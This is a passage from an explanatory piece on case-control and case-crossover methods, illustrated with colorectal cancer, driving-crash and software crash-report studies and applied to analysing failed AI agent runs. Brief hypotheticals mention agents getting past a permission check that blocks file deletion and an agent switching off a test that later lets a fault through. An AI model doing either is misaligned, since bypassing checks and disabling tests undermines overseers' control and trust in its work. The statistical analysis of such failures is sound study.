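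Four research assistants then coded everything in the GP notes from the two years before the diagnosis, without knowing who had cancer. The doctors had written these notes at the time, so patients' later memories could not affect them.

Rectal bleeding appeared in the notes of 148 cases (42.4%) and 73 controls (4.2%). Abdominal pain appeared in the notes of 148 cases and 163 controls. The resulting risk of cancer was 2.4% for bleeding and 1.1% for pain. Reading only the cancer patients' notes would not have revealed this difference, because the two symptoms were equally common in them.

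The calculation for bleeding uses Bayes' rule in its odds form:

1. Divide 42.4% by 4.2% to get the *likelihood ratio*, about 10.1. (This is s/q in the earlier notation.)
2. Convert the background risk of cancer, 0.25%, into odds of 1 to 399.
3. Multiply the two to get odds of 0.0254, which is a risk of 2.5%.

The difference from the published 2.4% probably comes from rounding and one adjustment. Exeter had 60,548 residents aged 40 or over, so 349 cases in five years is 0.23% per two years, and the same steps then give 2.29%. The researchers also divided their results by 0.944, which raises the figure to 2.4%. They did this because 5.6% of the controls they first selected had not seen a GP in the two years.

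The background risk has to cover two years because the controls had two years to report bleeding. *The CAPER studies* (Hamilton, 2009), a review of the series, describes the calculation as using annual incidence, but 0.25% fits only a two-year period. With one year's cancers and two years' symptoms, the calculated risk would have been about 1.2%.

Other studies found somewhat higher risks. *Symptoms and signs of colorectal cancer*, which followed 61,802 primary care patients, found a risk of 4.0% after rectal bleeding. Hamilton and colleagues quote 5.2% for patients whom a GP had referred to a specialist, but those patients are a selected group because their doctors already suspected something.

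Age also made a large difference, with a risk after bleeding of 1.4% for people aged 40 to 69 and 4.8% for those aged 70 or over. The overall 2.4% combines data from two populations, since the controls were as old as the cancer patients while the 0.25% describes everyone over 40. Matching comparison runs to failures, for instance on task length, creates the same problem, because the sign may not be as common overall as it is among runs that resemble the failures.

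Much of the association between bleeding and cancer also came from the last six months before diagnosis. When Hamilton and colleagues excluded those 180 days, the odds ratio for bleeding, adjusted for other symptoms, fell from 15 to 3.0. Bleeding therefore predicts a diagnosis within months much better than one a year away.

### Why the odds ratio survives the sampling

In the Exeter study, 148 of the 221 people with bleeding had cancer, or 67%. This percentage doesn't apply to patients in general, because the researchers chose how many controls to include. The next table shows how it changes with twice as many controls, and with each control counted as 80 people, which lowers the share of everyone in the study who had cancer to the true 0.25%.

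| | As studied | Twice the controls | Each control counted 80 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding, cancer | 148 | 148 | 148 |
| Bleeding, no cancer | 73 | 146 | 5,840 |
| No bleeding, cancer | 201 | 201 | 201 |
| No bleeding, no cancer | 1,671 | 3,342 | 133,680 |
| Share with cancer, bleeding | 67% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Share with cancer, no bleeding | 10.7% | 5.7% | 0.15% |
| Ratio of the two shares | 6.2 | 8.9 | 16.5 |
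| Odds ratio | 16.9 | 16.9 | 16.9 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of cancer with bleeding by the odds without it:

odds ratio = (148/73) / (201/1,671) = (148 × 1,671) / (73 × 201) = 16.9

Doubling the number of controls doubles both 73 and 1,671. One is in the numerator and the other in the denominator, so the change cancels. The same happens if the researchers keep only some of the cases, provided that bleeding doesn't affect which ones they keep.

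The statistician Jerome Cornfield pointed out in 1951 that when a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two risks. Here the odds ratio is 16.9 and the risk ratio is 16.5. A case-control study can therefore show that bleeding multiplies the risk about sixteenfold without data on how common the cancer is. Calculating the 2.5% risk for people with bleeding also requires the background rate.

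### Correcting a logistic regression

Analysts often want to use several signs together. *Logistic regression* models the log-odds of failure as an intercept plus a coefficient for each sign that is present. Each coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so if the model is right, sampling by outcome changes only the intercept, which then needs correcting.

Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, use Bayes' rule to show that the odds of failure among the kept records equal the true odds times the recording probability for failures divided by the recording probability for non-failures. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a constant shift. If researchers keep every failure and one in 80 non-failures, the shift is ln 80, or about 4.38.

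King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, developed their methods for political scientists studying rare events such as wars. They write the correction as

corrected intercept = fitted intercept − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

where τ is the share of failures in the whole population and ȳ is their share in the sample. They note that epidemiologists usually credit the method to Prentice and Pyke (1979).

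For the Exeter data, a regression on bleeding alone gives an intercept of −2.118 and a coefficient of 2.825. The sample share ȳ is 349/2,093, or 16.7%, and τ is 0.25%, so the correction is 4.380. Subtracting it from the intercept gives −6.498. Adding the coefficient gives log-odds of −3.673 for someone with bleeding, or a risk of 2.5%. Without the correction, the model would predict a risk of 67%.

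The alternative is to weight the records while fitting the model. Each case gets a weight of τ/ȳ, here 0.015, and each control gets (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ), here 1.197, so a control counts about 80 times as much as a case. The two methods can differ when the model is wrong, but with a single yes-or-no sign they give the same answer because the model can fit both groups exactly.

Fithian and Hastie use an invented disease to show how large the difference can be. A tenth of the population has a family history of the disease, and for these people eating oatmeal raises the log-odds of disease from −4 to −1, or the risk from about 2% to 27%. For everyone else, oatmeal lowers an already small risk. An analyst fits a model that assumes oatmeal has the same effect on everyone. In the full population, the fitted odds ratio is 4.0, because more than four-fifths of the disease occurs in people with a family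 history. In a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, it is 0.44, so oatmeal appears protective. The intercept correction does not fix this, because it does not change the coefficient. Weighting would bring the estimate back to 4.0 in a large sample.

The intercept correction works with any software and is slightly more precise if the model is right. Weighting is safer when the model may be wrong and the sample is large, but the usual formula for its standard errors is badly biased. King and Zeng supply a remedy and prefer weighting in most cases where τ is known. Analysts of AI runs should probably prefer it too, because few would be confident that a handful of signs combine in the simple way the model assumes.

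Logistic regression also tends to underestimate risk when there are few failures. For a simple model, King and Zeng give a rough formula for the error in the intercept, (p − 0.5)/(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of runs and p the average probability of failure. The error here depends far more on the number of failures than on the number of runs. With 5 failures in 1,000 runs, it is −0.10, so the estimated odds are about 10% too low. With 200 failures in a million runs, the odds are only 0.25% too low.

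### When the failure rate is uncertain

When nobody knows τ exactly, King and Zeng (2002), in *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies*, suggest stating a range that it must lie in and calculating the result at each end. The risk given the sign always rises with τ, and the ratio of the risks with and without the sign moves in only one direction, so the results at the two ends are the lower and upper bounds for each. The difference between the two risks can rise and then fall, so the analyst must also check for a peak inside the range.

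In their example, 60% of people with heart disease smoke, compared with 49% of healthy people, and between 5% and 15% of the population has heart disease. A smoker's risk is then between 6% and 18%, and a non-smoker's between 4% and 12%. These ranges overlap only because both risks depend on the same unknown rate of heart disease. At any rate between 5% and 15%, smokers have between 1.46 and 1.53 times the risk of non-smokers.

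The contrast is sharper for rectal bleeding. As the assumed two-year cancer rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the risk after bleeding rises from 1.0% to 4.8%, but the risk ratio only varies between 16.1 and 16.7. Uncertainty about the cancer rate therefore matters a lot when deciding whether a patient needs a colonoscopy, but very little when ranking symptoms.

If τ could take any value, the risk could be anything between 0 and 1. For an odds ratio (OR) above 1, the risk ratio would still lie between 1 and OR, and the difference in risk between 0 and (√OR − 1)/(√OR + 1). For bleeding, that difference could be anywhere from 0 to 61 percentage points, a range too wide to be useful.

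### Who can serve as a control

Controls need to reflect how common the sign is in the population that produced the cases. The simplest check is whether controls would have been included among the cases if they had developed the disease. In Exeter they would have been, because both groups came from the same practices and the researchers could identify nearly every cancer in the city.

King and Zeng describe a design that fails this check, in which researchers compare every liver cancer patient in a hospital with a random sample of the US population. To be included, the patients had to seek care, reach the right specialist and take the right tests, but the controls did not. Any habit linked to seeing doctors will then look like a cause of liver cancer.

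Choosing the controls from among hospital patients creates a different problem, called *Berkson's bias*, because the reason these patients are in hospital may be linked to the sign. *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* traces the problem to a 1946 argument by Joseph Berkson.

The earlier archive that kept every run with the warning sign and a tenth of the rest has the same bias. A developer who used its good runs as controls for all 100 failures would get an odds ratio of 1.35 instead of the true 13.5.

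Shakeri, Kamangar and colleagues (2012), in *Is Opium a Real Risk Factor for Esophageal Cancer*, compared two kinds of controls in north-eastern Iran. The pilot phase compared 130 patients with oesophageal cancer to 260 hospital patients who had other conditions. The main phase compared 300 cancer patients to 571 people from the same neighbourhoods. Among the controls, 28% of the hospital patients and 18% of the neighbours reported using opium. The odds ratio for opium was 1.09 with hospital controls and 1.77 with neighbours, and only the second was statistically significant.

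People in the region have traditionally taken opium for pain, and regular users may have more accidents, so pain and accidents could both bring opium users into hospital. A large survey of the same area also suggests that opium users were overrepresented among the hospital controls. After adjustment for age, sex and ethnicity, 17% of its participants used opium, compared with 16% of the neighbours and 23% of the hospital controls. The difference between the two odds ratios could still be due to chance (P = 0.15), and different patients took part in each phase. But when Shakeri and colleagues pooled all 430 cancer patients and compared them with each control group, the odds ratios were further apart, at 0.87 and 2.05.

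Both control groups gave similar results for cigarettes. A control group can be adequate for one sign but misleading for another, so a developer who has validated an archive on one behaviour can't assume it works for others.

Berkson's bias can also arise when researchers require controls to have had a test that rules out the disease. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* (Ueland, Basnet and colleagues, 2026) examined this in tears of the rotator cuff, a group of tendons in the shoulder. Doctors often need a scan to confirm a tear, so researchers may require that controls had a scan too, to be sure that their tendons were intact. But people get shoulder scans because their shoulders hurt, and diabetes is linked to other painful shoulder conditions. Type 1 diabetes appeared in 4% of the scanned controls, 1% of the controls chosen without that requirement,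 and 3% of cases. Its odds ratio was 0.75 with scanned controls and 1.78 with the others.

The two comparisons also used different cases, but about 3% of each group of cases had type 1 diabetes, so the controls account for the reversal. The second figure may be somewhat too high. The controls chosen without a scan averaged only 11 days of recorded care at the medical centre, while the groups of cases averaged between 28 and 48, so doctors there had fewer chances to note the controls' diabetes. However, the 1% rate among these controls agrees with the national rate.

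To fix the liver cancer problem, King and Zeng suggest choosing controls who took the same test, but they add that the result would then hold only for people with similar symptoms. The same limit applies to the shoulder study. Diabetes may be less common in people with a torn tendon than in people scanned for other reasons, but we can't tell from that whether diabetics in general have more tears than other people.

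The bias can also make a warning sign look stronger than it is. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* discusses a study of coffee and pancreatic cancer that used other patients of the same hospital doctors as controls. Some of these controls may have cut down on coffee because of their illnesses, which would make coffee look more dangerous than it is.

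### Controls with thinner records

Comparing patients with even well-chosen controls is misleading if the controls' records are less complete. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledged that doctors may record symptoms more thoroughly when they suspect cancer, which would inflate the estimated risk. They left out the code "change in bowel habit" because British doctors tend to use it when they already suspect cancer.

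If the gaps are equally common in both groups, they do little harm. Hamilton, Lancashire and colleagues (2009), in *The risk of colorectal cancer with symptoms at different ages*, repeated the research with 5,477 cases and 38,314 controls from a national electronic database. Rectal bleeding appeared in only 15.6% of cases and 1.2% of controls, around a third of the Exeter rates. The counts still give an odds ratio of about 15, compared with 17 in Exeter. (The likelihood ratio printed in the 2009 article, 6.0, does not match its own counts, which give 13.)

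Price, Stapley and colleagues (2016), in *Is omission of free text records a possible source of data loss*, found a case where the gaps in the records differed between cancer patients and controls. GPs in the database they used could record a symptom as a code or as typed text, and researchers normally see only the codes. Among patients with visible blood in their urine, the symptom was missing from the codes for 18% of those who turned out to have bladder cancer and 42% of the controls. Including the typed notes lowered the estimated risk of bladder cancer in patients with this symptom from 4.0% to 2.9%, and the estimated risk of pancreatic cancer in patients with jaundice from 12.8% to 6.3%.

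Price and colleagues think GPs tend to code the symptoms they consider important and type the rest as free text. An AI developer would introduce the same bias by searching for a sign in detailed incident reports when a model failed but in automatic summaries when it didn't.

### A random subgroup chosen at the start

Researchers can draw a random subgroup of everyone at the start, instead of sampling only people who stayed well, and then add all the remaining cases. *A Review of Published Analyses of Case-Cohort Studies* credits this *case-cohort design* to Prentice. *The Childhood Acute Illness and Nutrition (CHAIN) network nested case-cohort study protocol* applies it to deaths among acutely ill children in Africa and South Asia. A random 24% of the children included 658 survivors and 109 who died. The researchers then added the other 241 children who died, for a total of 350 deaths.

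Deaths are far too common in the combined data, so the analysis needs weights. *Case-cohort design in practice* describes one scheme in which every case has a weight of 1. Under that scheme, each survivor in a 24% sample would have a weight of about 4.

Comparing failures with a random subgroup of all runs gives a slightly different result from comparing them with ordinary controls. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, the sign appeared in 60 of 100 failures and 990 of 9,900 other runs. With controls drawn from the runs that did not fail, the odds ratio is (60/40)/(990/8,910), or 13.5. A random tenth of all the runs would contain about 105 with the sign and 895 without, including a few failures. Comparing the failures with this subgroup gives (60/40)/(105/895), or 12.8, which equals the risk of failure in runs with the sign divided by the risk in runs without it. The two designs give nearly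 the same number when failures are rare, but an analyst should know which design produced the data.

In practice, one subgroup can serve for many outcomes. *Multi-Omics for Mothers and Infants (MOMI) Consortium*, a 2026 project on pregnancy, chose the design partly because it can compare several complications with the same women and still estimate how common each one is. This matters even more for AI runs, because developers often discover new kinds of failure after the runs have finished. If the definition of a failure changes, controls selected for not having it may need replacing, but a random sample of all runs remains valid. Sampling controls separately for each failure still makes sense when close matching is important, such as when comparing runs on the same task.

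### How many controls are enough

A common rule says that more than about four controls per case add little. It follows from the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio, which for a table with cells a, b, c and d is

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

If the sign is equally common in both groups, the squared error with m controls per case is proportional to 1 + 1/m. This factor is 1.25 with four controls and 1.20 with five, so the fifth reduces the squared error by only 4%. Unlimited controls would reduce the factor only to 1, because the number of cases still limits the precision.

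However, this does not hold when the sign is much rarer among controls. In the Exeter data, the largest term in the formula comes from the 73 controls with bleeding. The table gives the standard error for different numbers of controls, relative to the standard error with unlimited controls.

| Controls per case | Sign equally common in both groups | Rectal bleeding in Exeter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.66 |
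| 2 | 1.22 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.27 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 1.14 |

Going from 4 to 20 controls per case would cut the error by 28% for bleeding, compared with 8% under the usual assumption. *Application of the matched nested case-control design to the secondary analysis* likewise advises that more than four controls can help when fewer than 10% of them have the exposure. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023), in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case*, add that the rule assumes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Studies that test thousands or millions of associations use much stricter thresholds and gain more from extra controls. The same applies to a developer who searches failure records for thousands of possible warning signs.

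King and Zeng recommend starting with all the failures and an equal number of non-failures, then adding random non-failures until the confidence interval is narrow enough. They expect this to rarely take more than two to five times as many non-failures as failures, but for a rare sign it can take many more. The developer with 200 failures, 120 of them with the sign, would have 800 comparison runs at four per failure. If the background rate were 0.5%, only about four of those runs would show the sign, and the odds ratio would be uncertain by a factor of almost three in either direction.

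## Ordinary driving as the comparison for car crashes

Gaps in doctors' notes can depend on what the doctor suspected. Road-safety researchers in the United States avoided this problem by fitting volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors that recorded every trip, so crashes and uneventful driving left the same kind of record. The researchers couldn't watch all the video, so they had to choose which seconds to examine, and their results depended heavily on how they chose the uneventful ones.

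### Finding crashes in millions of trips

The first study designed mainly to record what happens before crashes was the 100-Car study. It followed 109 main drivers in northern Virginia and around Washington, DC, for 12 to 13 months, according to Virginia Tech (2005), whose transportation institute carried it out. The main results appeared in NHTSA's *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (2006). (NHTSA is the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.)

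The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) did the same on a much larger scale, with about 3,500 drivers at six sites between 2010 and 2013. According to Owens, Dingus and colleagues (2018) in *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving*, algorithms looked for possible crashes by searching the recordings for hard braking, sharp sideways acceleration, large swerves and short times to collision. Together with drivers' own reports and automatic crash notifications, they produced about 700,000 candidate events, and trained reviewers checked each one. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* lists 1,549 confirmed crashes and 2,705 near-crashes from 5.5 million trip files, so only about 0.6% of the candidates were crashes or near-crashes. The hard-braking rule had the highest success rate.

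These rules only decided which recordings people watched, whereas a collider trigger decides what the experiment stores. The other recordings stayed on disk, so analysts could go back to them. But a crash that was too gentle to meet any of the thresholds, and that the driver never reported, would still have been treated as ordinary driving.

The definition of a crash also varied. NHTSA notes that the 100-Car study counted any physical contact, including hitting a curb at more than 35 mph. More than 600 of the crashes in SHRP 2 were minor tyre strikes, and most analyses exclude them, which leaves about 900.

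For each crash, reviewers coded what the driver was doing from five seconds before the event that triggered it until one second after. To learn how common each behaviour is in ordinary driving, they also coded randomly chosen samples of the same length, six seconds, called *baselines*. The number of baselines from each driver was proportional to the time that person spent driving above 5 mph, so the share of baselines with a behaviour estimates its share of all driving time, which is the background rate q.

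### Common weak risks and rare strong ones

Dingus, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, compared 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage with 19,732 baselines. The first two columns of figures in the table give their results for distractions, as NHTSA reproduces them. The last column is calculated from those two as the behaviour's share of driving times (odds ratio − 1). If the odds ratios reflect cause and effect, it gives the number of crashes that each behaviour would add to every 100 that would happen if everyone drove attentively.

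| Behaviour | Share of ordinary driving | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Added crashes per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hand-held phone use | 6.4% | 3.6 (2.9–4.5) | 17 |
| – Talking | 3.2% | 2.2 (1.6–3.1) | 3.8 |
| – Texting | 1.9% | 6.1 (4.5–8.2) | 9.7 |
| – Browsing | 0.7% | 2.7 (1.5–5.1) | 1.2 |
| – Reaching for the phone | 0.6% | 4.8 (2.7–8.4) | 2.3 |
| – Dialling | 0.1% | 12.2 (5.6–26.4) | 1.1 |
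| Any built-in device | 3.5% | 2.5 (1.8–3.4) | 5.3 |
| – Radio | 2.2% | 1.9 (1.2–3.0) | 2.0 |
| – Climate controls | 0.6% | 2.3 (1.1–5.0) | 0.8 |
| – Other, such as a touchscreen | 0.8% | 4.6 (2.9–7.4) | 2.9 |
| Reaching for another object | 1.1% | 9.1 (6.5–12.6) | 8.9 |
| Looking at something outside | 0.9% | 7.1 (4.8–10.4) | 5.5 |
| Eating | 1.9% | 1.8 (1.1–2.9) | 1.5 |
| Reading or writing | 0.1% | 9.9 (3.6–26.9) | 0.9 |

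Dialling has the highest odds ratio in the table, but drivers do it so rarely that talking on a hand-held phone would add more than three times as many crashes. The figures for dialling and for reading or writing are rough, because 0.1% of the baselines is only about 20 segments.

The contrast is larger for broader categories. Distraction of any kind roughly doubles the risk and occurs during more than half of all driving, so it would add about 50 crashes per 100. Speeding takes up only 2.8% of driving but multiplies the risk by about 13, so it would add about 33. Strong emotion raises the risk nearly tenfold, according to TheScienceBreaker's *distractions and emotions key factors in vehicle collisions*, an account by one of the researchers. A rare sign with a high odds ratio is better for an alert because it gives fewer false alarms for each failure it catches, but working on a common sign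 with a low odds ratio may do more to reduce the total number of failures.

Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) also reports that some suspected dangers, such as applying makeup, appeared in few or none of the crashes. This shows that they cause few crashes overall, but they may still be dangerous, because even a dangerous habit will rarely appear in crashes if hardly anyone has it.

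### What to compare a distracted driver with

Dingus and colleagues compared driving while talking on the phone with "model driving", their term for alert, attentive and sober driving, rather than with all driving by people who weren't talking on the phone. In *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving*, Young (2017) rebuilt the analysis from a later version of the database, again leaving out drivers with visible impairment, and found that this choice of comparison accounts for much of the result for talking.

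| Comparison | Crashes | Baselines | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All talking, against no distraction | 34 and 235 | 626 and 9,420 | 2.2 |
| All talking, against all other driving | 34 and 742 | 626 and 18,991 | 1.4 |
| Talking alone, against no distraction | 16 and 235 | 534 and 9,420 | 1.2 |
| Talking plus another distraction, against no distraction | 18 and 235 | 92 and 9,420 | 7.8 |

More than half of the drivers who crashed while talking were also doing something else, such as adjusting a device. The original comparison included the effect of those other activities in the effect of talking. The odds ratio is close to 1 when like is compared with like, as in either of the two middle rows. For predicting failures, the useful comparison is with all other driving, because an alert has to distinguish runs with the sign from all other runs, including those with other problems.

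Young then removed every record in which the driver made an error, such as cutting a corner, and the odds ratio fell below 1. Drivers made errors in 68% of the crashes with talking and 9% of the baselines with talking. This step is harder to defend because, if talking leads to errors and errors lead to crashes, removing the records with errors also removes the harm that the study was meant to measure.

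The choice of reference also affects the figures for drowsiness. Dingus reports in *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results* that a measure of eyelid closure identified drowsiness in about 6% of baselines and 10% of crashes. These percentages give an odds ratio of about 1.7, but the published value is 2.80. Young's counts suggest that the published value compares drowsy driving only with undistracted, unimpaired driving, which made up about 28% of crashes and 47% of baselines. With that reference, the ratio is (10/28)/(6/47), or about 2.8.

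Estimates of drowsiness also depend on how researchers detect it. Reviewers saw visible impairment of any kind, including from drink and drugs, in only 1.9% of baselines, less than a third of the rate the eyelid measure gave for drowsiness alone. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes* used the eyelid measure and found drowsiness in 8.8% of crashes, but it excluded 204 of the 905 crashes, mostly because glare, sunglasses or poor video hid the driver's eyes. If the excluded crashes happened mainly in bright daylight, when fewer drivers may be drowsy, 8.8% is too high.

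### Random or matched baselines

Owens and colleagues used the same SHRP 2 recordings but compared each crash with up to four baseline stretches of driving by the same person in the previous three months, at a similar time of day and speed and in similar weather, light, traffic and surroundings. They found 1,749 baselines for 566 crashes. The odds ratio for texting was 2.2, compared with 6.1 in the earlier study.

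Most of the difference between the two studies seems to come from their baselines. Drivers were texting in 7.4% of the 566 crashes and 4.0% of the matched baselines. The 4.0% is about twice the 1.9% that Dingus and colleagues found in driving as a whole. The odds ratio is therefore about 4 when the crashes are compared with driving as a whole, but about 1.9 when they are compared with the matched baselines. The rest of the difference is probably due to the "model driving" reference. These figures are rough because the two studies did not use exactly the same crashes.

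The 100-Car data show a similar drop. Owens and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis in which matching by driver, time and type of place lowered the odds ratio from 3.1 to 2.1 for complex distractions and from 2.1 to 1.3 for moderately complex ones.

The better choice of baseline depends on the question. People who text a lot may also drive badly in other ways. Matching removes that influence, so the matched figure is closer to the effect of texting itself. But an insurer who knows only that a driver is texting and wants to estimate the chance of a crash needs the random baselines, because the driver's other bad habits also affect that chance. Random comparison runs are likewise better for estimating q.

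Matching also excluded 182 of the 748 eligible crashes. These had no suitable baseline, often because the driver had just joined the study or was driving at an unusual time or on an unusual kind of road. The matched results therefore provide little evidence about crashes in unfamiliar conditions.

### Near-crashes as substitutes

Crashes are rare, so many studies also count near-crashes, in which the driver braked or swerved just in time. *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006), an early analysis of the 100-Car data, relied mainly on near-crashes and minor crashes. It found that dialling a hand-held phone significantly raised the risk but talking on one did not.

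A later NHTSA report evaluated how the practice affects the precision and bias of the estimated risk. The gain in precision can be large. Adding SHRP 2's 2,705 near-crashes to its 1,549 crashes nearly triples the number of events, which reduces the events' contribution to the standard error by about 40%.

Adding near-crashes to crashes leaves the odds ratio unbiased only if the warning sign is equally common in both. This means that once a dangerous situation has arisen, the sign must not affect whether it ends in a collision. *Applying the Crash Trifecta Approach to SHRP 2 Data* found that unsafe driving together with a brief lapse of attention contributed to over 25% of crashes but only 5% of near-crashes. If this combination also occurred in 5% of ordinary driving, the odds ratio would be 6.3 for crashes, 1 for near-crashes and 2.7 for the two pooled. The larger pooled sample would therefore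 give a more precise but much lower estimate than crashes alone.

A plausible reason for the difference is that avoiding a crash takes a timely reaction, which an inattentive driver is less likely to manage. The algorithms may add to the difference, because a driver who looks down at a phone and drifts past another car without braking may never trip a threshold.

Near-crashes may still be a reasonable substitute for crashes when studying some signs. Owens and colleagues describe a 2015 study of drivers at risk of hitting the car in front, which combined crashes with near-crashes and found an odds ratio of 5.6 for texting. Their own estimate from crashes alone was 6.3. The two estimates are close, but this is weak evidence for the substitution because the interval around the second runs from 0.7 to 53.

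AI developers face the same choice when a permission check stops an agent from deleting files. Counting blocked attempts as failures gives more data, but it biases the result if agents that show the warning sign get past the check at a different rate than agents that don't.

### Comparing a failure with its own past

Owens and colleagues used a *case-crossover* design, which the epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure introduced in 1991. It uses only units that failed, and compares the moments just before each failure with earlier moments of the same unit, which could be a driver, a patient or a run. Anything that stays constant within the unit, such as a driver's age or the difficulty of a task, cannot bias the comparison because it is the same on both sides.

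A 1997 study by Redelmeier and Tibshirani made the design widely known. They used phone records to compare the ten minutes before a crash with the same period on the previous day, and estimated that being on the phone multiplied the risk of a crash by about four.

An archive of only failures can support this kind of analysis if each record goes back far enough. Suppose a developer has 100 failed runs and checks two ten-step windows in each, one just before the failure and one from earlier in the run.

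| | Sign in the earlier window | No sign in the earlier window |
|---|---|---|
| Sign just before the failure | 12 | 24 |
| No sign just before the failure | 8 | 56 |

In 68 runs the two windows agree, and these runs contain no information about timing. The other 32 are *discordant pairs*, in which only one window has the sign. If the sign made no difference, that window would be the later one about half the time. If the sign multiplies the odds of failure by OR, the window with the sign is the one before the failure with probability OR/(1 + OR). Here that happened in 24 of 32 pairs, or three-quarters, so

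odds ratio = 24 / 8 = 3

The standard error of the log odds ratio is √(1/24 + 1/8), which gives a 95% interval of 1.3 to 6.7 for the odds ratio. Ignoring the pairing and comparing 36 out of 100 windows with 20 out of 100 would give an odds ratio of only 2.25.

With several earlier windows per failure, analysts usually use conditional logistic regression, as Columbia Public Health's *Case-Crossover Study Design* explains. For each failure, the model gives the probability that it followed window k instead of one of the others:

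P(k) = exp(βxₖ) / sum of exp(βxⱼ) over all the windows

where x is 1 if the window has the sign and 0 if it doesn't, and exp(β) is the odds ratio. With two windows this reduces to the ratio of discordant pairs.

Discordant pairs can be scarce. Owens and colleagues also tried the 1997 approach of using the previous day as the comparison, but only 84 of the 900 crashes involved someone who had been driving at the same time the day before. Nine of those drivers were texting before the crash and five were texting the day before. The published odds ratio is 5.0, with an interval from 0.6 to 43. These figures imply six discordant pairs, five with texting only before the crash and one with texting only on the previous day.

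### Why this does not give the background rate

The case-crossover odds ratio describes how the sign's timing relates to failure within failed runs. In the example, the ratio would be 3 whether the sign appeared in 1% or 50% of similar windows in successful runs.

Estimating q from the earlier windows, which would give 20% in the example, may bias the result even though nothing had gone wrong yet. These windows come from runs that later failed, which may involve harder tasks or a weaker model. In the driving data, using the 4.0% from the crash-involved drivers' earlier trips instead of the 1.9% from all driving would roughly halve the ratio s/q for texting, from 3.9 to 1.9.

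The design can miss even a sign that predicts failure perfectly. If the sign appears in every window of every failed run and never in a successful one, there are no discordant pairs and the odds ratio cannot be calculated.

### Trends, windows and signs that persist

Maclure and Mittleman (2000) concluded from the first decade of case-crossover studies that the design works best when the exposure comes and goes, its effect is immediate and short-lived, and the outcome is abrupt. Texting and car crashes fit this description well, but many warning signs in AI runs do not.

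The design also assumes that, apart from the failure, the sign is as likely in one window as in the other, a condition that *Case-Crossover Study Design* calls exchangeability. A trend within runs violates this assumption. Suppose an agent's messages become more erratic as its context fills up, so that the sign appears in 10% of early windows and 30% of late ones, whether or not the run fails. If the windows are independent, 27% of pairs will have the sign only in the late window and 7% only in the early one, giving an odds ratio of 3.9 even though the sign is unrelated to failure. Checking the same two positions in successful runs would reveal the trend, and dividing by their odds ratio would remove it, but an archive of failures has no successful runs. Choosing an earlier window closer to the failure reduces the trend's effect, but the sign's effect may then spill over from one window to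 the other.

The length of the window also affects the estimate. When Owens and colleagues looked at the 30 seconds before each crash instead of six, the odds ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.3 for tasks that involve looking at or handling a phone, and from 1.9 to 1.1 for reaching for or answering it. The odds ratio for texting rose slightly, from 2.2 to 2.6. Reaching for a phone takes only a moment, so a long window includes many cases where the driver had finished well before the danger arose. A very short window misses signs that take time to have an effect. Analysts should choose the length in advance and report other lengths as checks, because trying several and reporting the strongest result overstates the association.

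Signs that persist once they appear cause the most serious problem. If an agent switches off a test and never switches it back on, the test can be off in the late window only, or in both, but never in the early window only. Every discordant pair then has the sign in the late window, so the odds ratio is infinite even if switching off the test is harmless. The developer can instead count only the step where the sign first appears, which works if any danger passes quickly. But if an agent switches off a test at step 20 and the missing test lets a fault through at step 300, that first appearance may fall in the early window and count as evidence that the sign is harmless. For signs like this, the developer needs to compare whole runs, including runs that ended well.

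## Crash reports and sampled counts in software

Comparing whole runs requires some record of the runs that ended well, and most software keeps none. When a program crashes, the computer can send the program's developer a detailed report, but it sends nothing when the program finishes normally. Software engineers have found ways to record successful runs that use fewer resources than storing everything, such as counting a few simple facts in every run, or holding full records briefly and discarding most of them.

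### What an archive of crashes can answer

*Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Hunt, Glerum and colleagues, 2009) describes Windows Error Reporting, which Microsoft started in 1999. Ten years later, the system covered about a billion computers. It sorts reports into "buckets", each meant to correspond to one bug. Most reports contain only a bucket's label, and the server adds one to that bucket's count. If programmers need more detail, the server requests a small dump of the computer's memory, then larger dumps or log files if necessary.

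Such an archive shows which failures are most common. In a trial of Office 2010, the top 20 bugs accounted for 30% to 50% of all error reports. The archive also shows whether a fix worked. In February 2007 a piece of malware was causing almost 1.2 million crash reports a day, and within three days of Microsoft's update the number fell below 100,000. These figures count reports rather than computers, and one computer sent 27,000 of them. Programmers can also look for what the failures have in common. One programmer searched 10,000 memory dumps to see how often the same part of the system was holding a particular lock.

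The archive leaves out computers that kept working, but Microsoft partly compensated for this by comparing crashes with other crashes. In one group of reports, 96% of the computers were running a particular company's device driver. The driver appeared in well under 96% of all other error reports, so Microsoft contacted the company, which found a memory bug in its code.

Using other crashes as controls has the same weakness as using hospital patients. Suppose 10% of computers have a driver that makes every kind of crash nine times as likely. The driver will appear in half the reports in every bucket, so comparing buckets won't reveal its effect.

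Trends over time are also hard to measure without data on normal use. To show that crashes from most kinds of driver fell between 2004 and 2006, *Debugging in the (Very) Large* divides the number of driver crashes by the number of crashes from hardware failures. This works only if the hardware failure rate stayed roughly constant, which Microsoft's engineers said they could not yet prove.

### Counting simple conditions in every run

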